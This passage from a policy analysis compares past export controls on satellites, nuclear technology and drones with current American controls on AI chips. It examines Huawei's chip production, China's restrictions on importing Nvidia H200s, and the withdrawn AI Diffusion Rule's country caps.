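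The ITAR-free satellites did not last either. The State Department found that the most profitable of them, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of controlled parts, because some American suppliers had shipped components without the required licences. By 2013 Thales Alenia had dropped the line. Congress had by then repealed the 1999 requirement, as Ostrove describes in *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward*. The change took effect in November 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China, so a customer who wanted a Chinese launch still had to avoid American parts.

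So these controls mostly shifted business from one member of the Western alliance to another. A buyer outside the alliance that wants an alternative to Nvidia has no French manufacturer to buy from. American content is also harder to remove from chips, because a satellite maker had to replace certain components, whereas a chipmaker trying to escape American law would also have to replace its design software and factory equipment.

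### Nuclear technology

Two kinds of nuclear plant can produce bomb material. Enrichment plants concentrate the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both also serve civil nuclear power, so a government can buy one without admitting an interest in weapons.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition among suppliers largely determines how many countries get nuclear weapons. A buyer with several suppliers to choose from can play them off against each other to get a lower price, better equipment and looser inspections. The great powers can prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel that refuses to sell the most dangerous plants and insists on inspections for other equipment. According to Gheorghe's theory, they manage this best when one power dominates and worst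 when several powers are in intense rivalry. She tested the theory by identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and by using archival records to study three buyers.

India bought nuclear technology before any supplier cartel existed. In the 1950s its officials told the Americans about the benefits Moscow was offering, and gave the British just enough information about their talks with France to worry them. Washington and Moscow both wanted to sell to India, partly because each feared the other would be too lax. Canada and the United States jointly supplied a reactor, Britain supplied the design of another, and American technology went into a reprocessing plant. India refused to put imported facilities under international safeguards. It produced plutonium in 1964, and in May 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium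 from the Canadian reactor.

Romania used similar methods from inside the Soviet bloc. In 1967 Moscow offered it a reactor on condition that it use Soviet fuel and return the fuel after use, which would have given Moscow considerable control. Romania bought Canadian reactors instead, and in 1978 it bought equipment for extracting plutonium from a French company whose inspection terms were looser than those of an American competitor. Despite these large purchases of sensitive technology from the West, Romania remained in the Warsaw Pact throughout.

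In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The US government had stopped guaranteeing fuel for Brazil's planned reactors, which gave Brazil a reason to look beyond American suppliers. The US objected, but West Germany went ahead. Only one of the eight reactors ever produced power, and the German enrichment method never worked on an industrial scale. Meanwhile, Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in secret, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium.

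India's test and growing competition among sellers led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. France and West Germany opposed it at first but joined under pressure from Washington and Moscow. Under guidelines adopted in January 1976, members were not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and had to require strict inspections if they sold one anyway. They could still sell reactors.

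When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, the Ford administration offered it a share in a multinational reprocessing centre. The administration then realised that the offer gave Seoul a chance to bargain, and turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. Seoul began to back down in January 1976 and had abandoned the attempt by 1981.

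South Korea also ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in April 1975, after Canada made a reactor sale depend on it. The treaty offers help with civil nuclear power to countries that renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. South Korea had signed it in 1968 but put off ratifying it. Of these episodes, this is the clearest in which the threat of losing a technology brought a reluctant state into an agreement.

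American pressure eventually stopped France's planned sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan as well, but smuggling networks helped Pakistan acquire centrifuges, and it built a bomb with enriched uranium. It later supplied enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. A cartel of the main suppliers therefore failed to keep the technology from Pakistan, and then from Pakistan's customers.

Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and only North Korea after that, while South Africa gave its weapons up. However, the seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which their own cartel would never have stopped. Without them, the rate was one new nuclear state every six years before the Suppliers Group and one every eight years in the rest of the Cold War. The South Korean and Romanian cases are better evidence for her theory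 than this small difference, because they show particular buyers running out of sellers.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

The United States could also punish countries that sought nuclear weapons by cutting off things unrelated to nuclear technology. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examines this threat using global data from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat credible by passing laws that required sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons. Miller finds that from then on, the threat deterred countries that depended heavily on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Only isolated regimes with less to lose went ahead, so the sanctions that the United States did impose usually failed.

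Drezner described this problem of unrecorded concessions for sanctions in general. According to *Roundtable XI-9*, a collection of reviews (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Miller's later book finds that sanctions stopped a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases. Miller measures dependence by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. South Korea and Taiwan scored high, but he thinks they started programmes only because sanctions seemed unlikely before the new laws.

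One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the Suppliers Group appeared at almost the same time as the sanctions laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. South Korea faced a united group of sellers and American threats at once, so its case fits both Miller's and Gheorghe's explanations. If Gheorghe is right, withholding AI chips will work only while sellers act together. Miller's explanation implies that it can work even when another seller exists, if the buyer needs enough other things from the United States.

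In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller also argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a country easier to deter, because sanctions could then cut off its fuel and equipment as well. By the same reasoning, Washington has more leverage over a country whose data centres run on Nvidia chips than over one that never received any.

The nuclear restrictions have lasted about half a century, although they have weakened. China has sold reactors to Pakistan despite the Suppliers Group's rules, and by 2018 Saudi Arabia was seeking bids from several countries for a large nuclear programme. Gheorghe expects more of this as great-power rivalry grows. But Bell (2023) lists many American successes, including persuading or coercing West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes.

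Outsiders should be less willing to comply with limits on AI chips than with limits on nuclear technology. Suppliers could refuse a country a reprocessing plant and still sell it reactors, so it lost little that its economy needed. The chips that could train a dangerous model are the same ones that a bank or hospital would use, so refusing them harms a country's economy much more. Inspectors also had a few hundred sensitive nuclear plants to watch, while Nvidia and its competitors ship millions of chips.

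### Why the outcomes differed

A substitute did not have to match the American product. Chinese drones were worse than Reapers but sold well because they could do what most buyers wanted them to do. Pakistan's centrifuges were good enough for North Korea. When a buyer could find an adequate substitute, the better quality of American technology gave Washington little power to stop the purchase, though it gave some buyers a reason to return to American suppliers later.

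Cooperation between rivals made the greatest difference to supply. The Soviet Union helped run the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the last fifteen years of the Cold War because it had its own reasons to oppose the spread of the bomb. One reason, according to Andrew Coe's review of Miller's book, was that if Washington had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same, and both would have lost influence without gaining an advantage. China had no comparable reason to stop selling drones to Iraq. Nor does it have an obvious reason to help the United States keep ordinary AI chips from Brazil, although it might agree to keep a particularly dangerous capability from everyone.

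Dependence on the United States affected a country's choices only when Washington used it as leverage. Jordan and the UAE relied on American military support, much as South Korea did, yet they bought Chinese drones without much hesitation. The United States had threatened to end South Korea's reactor financing and all nuclear trade if it went ahead with a French reprocessing plant. With drones, it declined to sell its own but, as far as is publicly known, threatened no serious penalty for buying China's. In the terms of the earlier model, Washington made the rival's offer worse only for South Korea.

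South Korea could also see that it would end the pressure and keep its civil reactors if it cancelled one order and ratified a treaty that most countries had already signed. Jordan had no comparable way to get an American drone.

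## Have chip controls given other countries a Chinese supplier to turn to?

Jordan and Iraq could buy armed drones from China because China had drones to sell. A country that loses access to American AI chips can turn to China only if China makes usable chips and has some left after supplying Chinese buyers. China's chip industry could grow fast and still sell everything at home. Critics of the controls often overlook this when they argue that denial sped up the industry and so gave every country an alternative to Nvidia.

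### A programme older than the controls

China set out to make its own chips long before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 the government created a national semiconductor investment fund with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set targets for replacing imported components. The fund raised about 204 billion yuan in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. The last increase was the largest, which fits the view that the controls led Beijing to try harder, but three rounds of funding are too few to show a change in the trend.

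Huawei's AI chips also predate the 2022 controls. The company released CANN, the software that lets programmers use its Ascend processors, in 2018. TSMC manufactured the first Ascend generation until 2020, when the first Trump administration barred it from making chips for Huawei. That ban disrupted Huawei more than the 2022 controls did, but the company still went on to release the Ascend 910B, the 910C and, in 2026, the 950.

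Until 2025, much of this apparent progress toward self-sufficiency depended on foreign parts that Chinese firms had stockpiled or obtained by evading export controls. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's 910B and 910C chips in 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI says Huawei got about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a front company. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Chinese firms had also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect.

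### What Chinese factories can make

The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it uses older ones and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and causes more faults. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

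Faults matter more for large dies. If a wafer has D defects per square millimetre, scattered at random, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is roughly

e^(−DA).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of the dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its newer 950 uses two of about 400. By the same formula, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, so Huawei would get twice as much working silicon from each wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its real yields, but this gain probably explains why the 950 has less computing power on paper than the 910C.

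SMIC's capacity is no longer the tightest limit. In a 2025 forecast, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which the Ascend line would need at most 20,000. Memory is scarcer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had barely begun to produce the high-bandwidth kind when the year started, and Huawei designed one version of the 950 around slower memory that CXMT could supply in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

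| Chip | Units | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI says the smuggling figures are guesses. If they are about right, a third of the chips, with more than two-fifths of the total computing power, still depend on foreign memory. The stockpile should run out this year, and Huawei will then have to replace those chips before its output can grow.

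### Does cutting a country off build its industry?

The best historical evidence that losing access to imports can help a domestic industry grow comes from French cotton spinning. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade from 1806 to 1813, which forced British goods onto roundabout routes and raised the cost of reaching northern France far more than the south. Juhász compared French regions before and after the blockade and found that those with more protection from British competition expanded mechanised cotton spinning more. They kept an advantage for decades after the blockade ended.

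The blockade, however, protected French spinners from British yarn while leaving them access to the machines they needed to make their own. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China works in much the same way, since it leaves Chinese customers with only Chinese firms to buy from. Controls on lithography machines and memory instead make it harder for those firms to produce chips. Washington has imposed both, so the French case supports the argument that banning chip sales backfires, but not that the other controls do.

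At present, the limits on production matter more. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). When a company already sells all it can make, new demand raises its prices and profits before its output. Those profits can pay for research and new factories, so the ban on Nvidia's best chips may still help Huawei over several years.

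It may help in software sooner. Nvidia's advantage owes much to CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers know. Nvidia has improved CUDA for years by fixing problems its most demanding customers ran into. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips could help Huawei improve its own platform, CANN, in the same way, although it considers this process barely under way.

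Crosignani and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the rules did not cover, and together these suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. The controls therefore left Chinese competitors a wider gap to fill than the rules alone would have created. The study does not measure how well those competitors filled it.

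*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in technical fields affected by the American restrictions with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unaffected fields, while applications from within China did not fall significantly. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, which the study tentatively attributes to weaker incentives to innovate once the American market shrank. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to invent more. But patents are a poor measure of factory output, and a company that has given up on selling abroad has less reason to patent there.

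Demand from customers who could no longer buy Nvidia chips has probably helped Huawei. But nobody has shown that the controls have increased the number of advanced AI chips China makes. They have most likely reduced it, because chipmaking tools and memory limit China's production.

### Chips that Beijing would not let in

If chip controls push a country to build its own industry, lifting them might bring it back as a customer. The United States has tried this with China twice.

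The H20 was a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, and a report quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) put Nvidia's loss at $8 billion in a single quarter. In July the administration changed its mind. Chinese regulators then called Nvidia in to explain alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. By September, Beijing had barred China's large technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* described as "a strong sign of its faith in its domestic capabilities". In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use only Chinese chips.

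McGuire instead thought China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic, to get permission to buy a better chip. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and the Bureau of Industry and Security made licences possible in January.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that hardly any chips had arrived. That month, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, which takes a lot of computing, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models. The first deliveries came in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case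 import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Even at $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000, so Nvidia must have sold most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters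 or not yet booked it as sold, unless the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

McGuire's explanation that Beijing refused the H20 only to bargain for a better chip now looks weaker, because Beijing has kept out the H200 too. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's later generation, which Washington still refuses to sell, but it probably wouldn't leave 600,000 useful chips in storage just to bargain for that.

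The refusal does not show that China can do without Nvidia, because its big technology companies clearly still want American hardware. By the end of October, the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial Chinese market had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no special permission, worth over $35 billion at list price. Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so the Nvidia orders are worth nearly three times as much. The orders may not be delivered, though, and Beijing could stop them too.

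The most likely explanation is that Beijing rations imports. It lets in enough Nvidia chips for its best AI companies to keep training new models and reserves most of the remaining demand for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Washington had also banned and then allowed the H20 within about three months, which gave Beijing good reason to expect another ban. So when Washington lifted the controls, Chinese companies returned as customers, but their government was still unwilling to depend on the United States.

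Most other countries have no chipmaker like Huawei to protect, so they would probably go back to buying from Nvidia more readily than China did, even if some no longer trusted the US to keep supplying them.

### Nvidia's case against the controls

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. He argued that selling to China would preserve America's technological lead and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology (*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show*, 2026). If Chinese programmers keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, Huawei has no users of its own platform to learn from. Nvidia's Chinese revenue also pays for research in the United States. In 2025 Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

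He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, because Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. McGuire, his most persistent opponent, had a different kind of stake. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden while that administration was tightening the controls he now defends.

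McGuire replied to Huang by comparing how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia could produce. In December 2025 he calculated from the companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. He then multiplied performance by output to estimate each company's total. In his middle scenario, Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, and would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. In a scenario he called aggressive, he doubled Huawei's output, and the figure rose to about 5% in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

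Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's aggressive scenario. Its estimate for 2026, 1.5 million, is also well above his middle case. He seems to have underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, partly with stockpiled foreign parts. His main conclusion still holds because Nvidia is so far ahead. Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 come to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

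These conversions depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap between the best chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The newer report compares later chips and gives a gap of nearly sevenfold. The comparison also depends on the number format. The Ascend 950 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, roughly the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, so Tom's Hardware ranks one version of it above the H100. On 8-bit numbers, the 950 is only half as fast as the H100. Huawei's total output would not be comparable to Nvidia's under any of these measures.

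Huang's argument that programmers are hard to move off a software platform they know has held up better. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run trained models. But if four years of controls have not moved these developers off Nvidia's platform, the controls have done less damage to American dominance than Huang feared.

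His point about lost revenue is weak as long as Nvidia can sell nearly all its products elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty companies by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found no harm to their innovation from the semiconductor controls.

The harder problem for McGuire's argument is that China may catch up over time. In a podcast by the Council on Foreign Relations, his own institution, he agreed that China had caught up in technologies where people thought it could not, according to CFR's transcript. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. McGuire wrote that the Ascend 960, Huawei's first chip designed to beat the H200, would appear at the end of 2027. In September 2026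 Huawei announced one version for the first quarter of 2027 and another for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The earlier dates don't show how many chips Huawei will produce, but a forecast that Huawei will keep falling behind depends on it keeping to its old schedule.

McGuire is much closer to the truth about 2026. Huang's prediction is mostly about the 2030s and could still come true.

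### What is left for foreign buyers

McGuire pointed out that China made too few chips to equip large data centres both at home and abroad, and he knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. He warned that if the United States sold China millions of H200s, China could spare its own chips for export. On this reasoning, denying chips to China makes it a worse supplier for other countries, as in Clayton and colleagues' model. So far, too few H200s have entered the mainland to test his prediction.

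Huawei's export record is consistent with a chip shortage. In August 2026 it offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips. According to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, this would be the first confirmed Ascend export, after more than a year of trying without a completed deal. In 2025 Huawei had offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the best. Reports from other countries describe only possible deals. In June Huawei was still considering whether to deploy Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. In September Malaysia was evaluating the chips and had announced no decision, according to Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2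 billion sovereign AI cloud*. Brazil was in negotiations by December.

Driving Brazil or Malaysia toward Huawei might strengthen it in future, but its rise so far has depended on Chinese buyers.

A foreign buyer has to compete with Chinese buyers for Huawei's better chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, that is half of the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026.

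But many governments want only a small national system, and China can supply that whenever it chooses. The Egyptian offer amounts to 0.13% of Huawei's output for 2026. Twenty offers of the same size would take less than 3%, a small share to give up if Beijing wants the friendships or wants to prove that its technology sells. A country with larger plans would have much more trouble. To match a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it would need about 170,000 average Ascend chips, or 11% of Huawei's annual output. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported a halt to deliveries across much of that region in late November, and Huawei could not replace them at scale.

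The appeal of Huawei's chips also depends on what the buyer wants to do. Training needs raw computing speed, while chips that run finished models often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. At those prices, the Nvidia chip gives more than three times as much computing per dollar, but the two move about the same amount of data per dollar. A ministry that wants to run existing models on its own premises might choose Huawei's chip at those prices, though Huawei's later price rise may have made it worse value for moving data too. The ministry would also need staff who can work with CANN, Huawei's software, and few countries have engineers as capable as the ones who gave up at DeepSeek.

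The supply of Chinese chips should improve later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, hardly more than it makes in 2026 with foreign memory. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with memory production up eighteenfold, it would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will make in 2026. China could supply other countries without matching Nvidia if it had chips to spare. How much it would export depends on its own demand, which is also growing fast.

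Until then, Beijing has a say in who gets the few chips that go abroad. Huawei is leading a government-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology overseas, and with so few chips to sell, it will probably favour the countries that matter most to Chinese diplomacy. A country that turns to Huawei because Washington's conditions are too political may find that supply from China also depends on politics.

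## What did the attempt to cap chip sales to most countries show?

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many American AI chips most countries could buy. It was the broadest American attempt so far to restrict other countries' chip supply while telling them how to get more. At the time, China had hardly any AI chips to spare for foreign buyers. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, so the episode can only show how governments reacted to the threat of caps.

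### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence for sales of advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the United States and 18 others in a favoured group, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on. The existing bans stayed in place for China, Russia, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, fell between these two groups.

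For a middle-group country, officials would normally approve licences until the country had received a total of 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 through 2027. After that, they would refuse them. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s.

The cap had several exceptions. A buyer could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, as long as the seller notified the Bureau. Data-centre operators could also apply for trusted status. An operator from the favoured group needed only one approval to build in most of the world. It could put no more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25% in all of them combined. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

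An operator from the middle group could apply for approval in a particular country. Its allowance would grow every quarter, at a pace meant to keep it about a year behind the clusters that train the most advanced models. Washington could also raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government gave suitable assurances that it would protect the chips.

| What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
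|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A whole country with assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved local operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved local operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Brazil was in the middle group, with a national cap of 50,000 H100s. That many would have cost about $1.25 billion at the prices in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, several times the budget of the supercomputer Brazil now wants to install near Natal. Brazil could have doubled the cap by giving assurances. A single Brazilian operator that passed American vetting could have had 320,000 by 2027, outside the national cap. An American cloud company that owned a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil. The rule was therefore strictest toward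 buyers who wanted a lot of chips without American vetting.

CSIS objected that the cap would allow fewer chips as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s. But the fewer chips would do the same amount of computing, so a country would fall behind only in comparison with others. The Bureau's own schedule implied that it would fall far behind, because the allowance for approved local operators, which was supposed to follow the largest training clusters, grew eightfold by 2027 while the national cap stayed the same.

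### Who would have run out of chips

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that the cap left room for much of the commercial use in most countries, because most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 of these chips. But they expected India to reach its limit quickly. CSIS found only four middle-group countries with more than a gigawatt of planned AI data centres.

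For those few, the cap was tight. Malaysia was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 50,000 of them would use about 70 megawatts, or only 4% of the capacity Malaysia was preparing for such chips. Brazil had a similar problem if it wanted more than a national supercomputer, because one company there had proposed a campus of 4.75 gigawatts.

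The rule would have left some middle-group countries better off. Since 2023, buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them make small purchases without one.

In the terms of the earlier model, the penalty for staying neutral was close to zero for most countries and large for a few. The reward for giving assurances was just as uneven, because permission to buy another 50,000 chips is of no benefit to a government that will not use the first 50,000. Malaysia and India had reason to want a higher cap, but even the doubled cap fell far short of their plans, so they would have needed trusted operators too.

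The terms for operators also came close to an exclusivity clause. CSIS expected that companies in the middle group would have to cut their supply-chain ties with China to win approval, which would be expensive for those that had built their networks with Chinese equipment. A government could get a higher cap, but the rule didn't mention any way for it to join the favoured group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington should have made clear that moving up was negotiable.

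### Would the caps have sent buyers to China?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the best-known case against the rule in February 2025, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He argued that customers in the middle group now doubted they could get enough American technology and would look for other suppliers, and he called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector." Nvidia had already protested in January, as Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions*. Oracle, another American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

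These companies all stood to lose sales, but the rule would also have weakened Microsoft's competitors. Data-centre owners in the middle group often borrow heavily and need tenants quickly. CSIS expected many of them to lease their space to large American cloud companies that already had American approval, rather than wait for their own. On this view, the usual response to the caps would have been to rent computing power from Microsoft or one of its American rivals. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, likewise wrote that the rule used computing power as leverage over how AI spreads, with providers from the favoured countries in the lead.

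The main reply to Smith, which CSIS also made, was that China could not replace the chips Washington withheld. CSIS cited an Epoch AI count in which only two of the 263 AI models with known hardware had used Huawei's chips. Huawei's export record since then supports this reply. If Washington had enforced the caps, Malaysia could not have filled its data centres with Chinese chips in 2025 or 2026.

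According to GeekWire, Smith compared the situation to the spread of Chinese 5G equipment. The comparison is weak for those two years because Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell. He was more persuasive about trust. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) quotes him as saying that Beijing was using the rules to tell other countries they could not rely on the United States. Beijing can make that argument before it has any chips to export, and a government convinced by it may choose a Chinese supplier years later.

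CSIS accepted that China could not fill the gap soon but still thought the rule might backfire. It expected some middle-group countries to jointly develop chips good enough for ordinary business uses and to rely more on open-weight models. This would make neutrality more attractive without aligning them with China. Developing the chips would take years and a lot of money, and CSIS acknowledged that most efforts to build AI chips on open designs were at an early stage.

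The two sides were partly talking about different countries. A cap above a country's demand gave its buyers little reason to turn to China, but also gave Washington little leverage. Washington had leverage where the cap was tight, which is also where Smith's warning was most plausible in the long run. A supplier that defends a cap as harmless to nearly every country cannot also expect it to bring nearly all of them into an agreement.

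### What governments did before May

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, because the rule put 17 of the EU's 27 member states in the middle group. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk, and said that the two looked forward to working with the next administration. In February the European Parliament scheduled a debate. Its *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reported that members feared the tiers would divide the single market, since a company in France could buy freely while one in Poland could not.

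India and Israel complained that Washington had left them out of the favoured group. The Biden administration had tried and failed to reach a broad agreement on AI with the UAE. As far as is publicly known, no government gave the assurances that would have raised its cap, and none ordered Chinese chips because of the rule.

This tells us little about what governments would have done under working caps. They had four months, and the administration that wrote the rule left office after the first week. Nobody could be sure what the next one would do, and CSIS wrongly expected it to keep the rule and probably expand it. A government that waited lost almost nothing, because it could still buy chips. The lack of signed assurances is therefore weak evidence that the offer was poor. Huawei had so little to sell that the lack of orders for Chinese chips is equally weak evidence of loyalty.

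The complaints are somewhat more informative. The European Commission, India and Israel wanted more American chips and better standing with Washington, and used the threat to ask for both. Governments that expected to replace Nvidia easily would have had less reason to ask. But these governments are friendly to the United States, and Drezner's work on sanctions suggests that friendly governments would bargain rather than break away.

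The countries that objected also got what they wanted without accepting any conditions. When the Bureau withdrew the rule, it cited harm to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, along with industry's concerns about innovation and access to foreign markets, according to the law firm O'Melveny. How much the foreign complaints mattered is unclear, because American companies were lobbying for the same result and the new administration had little commitment to its predecessor's policy. Still, the models discussed earlier leave out the possibility that an outsider, besides joining, defecting or putting up with the penalty, can try to get the threat withdrawn, with support from companies that want to sell to it.

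### Warning buyers off Huawei

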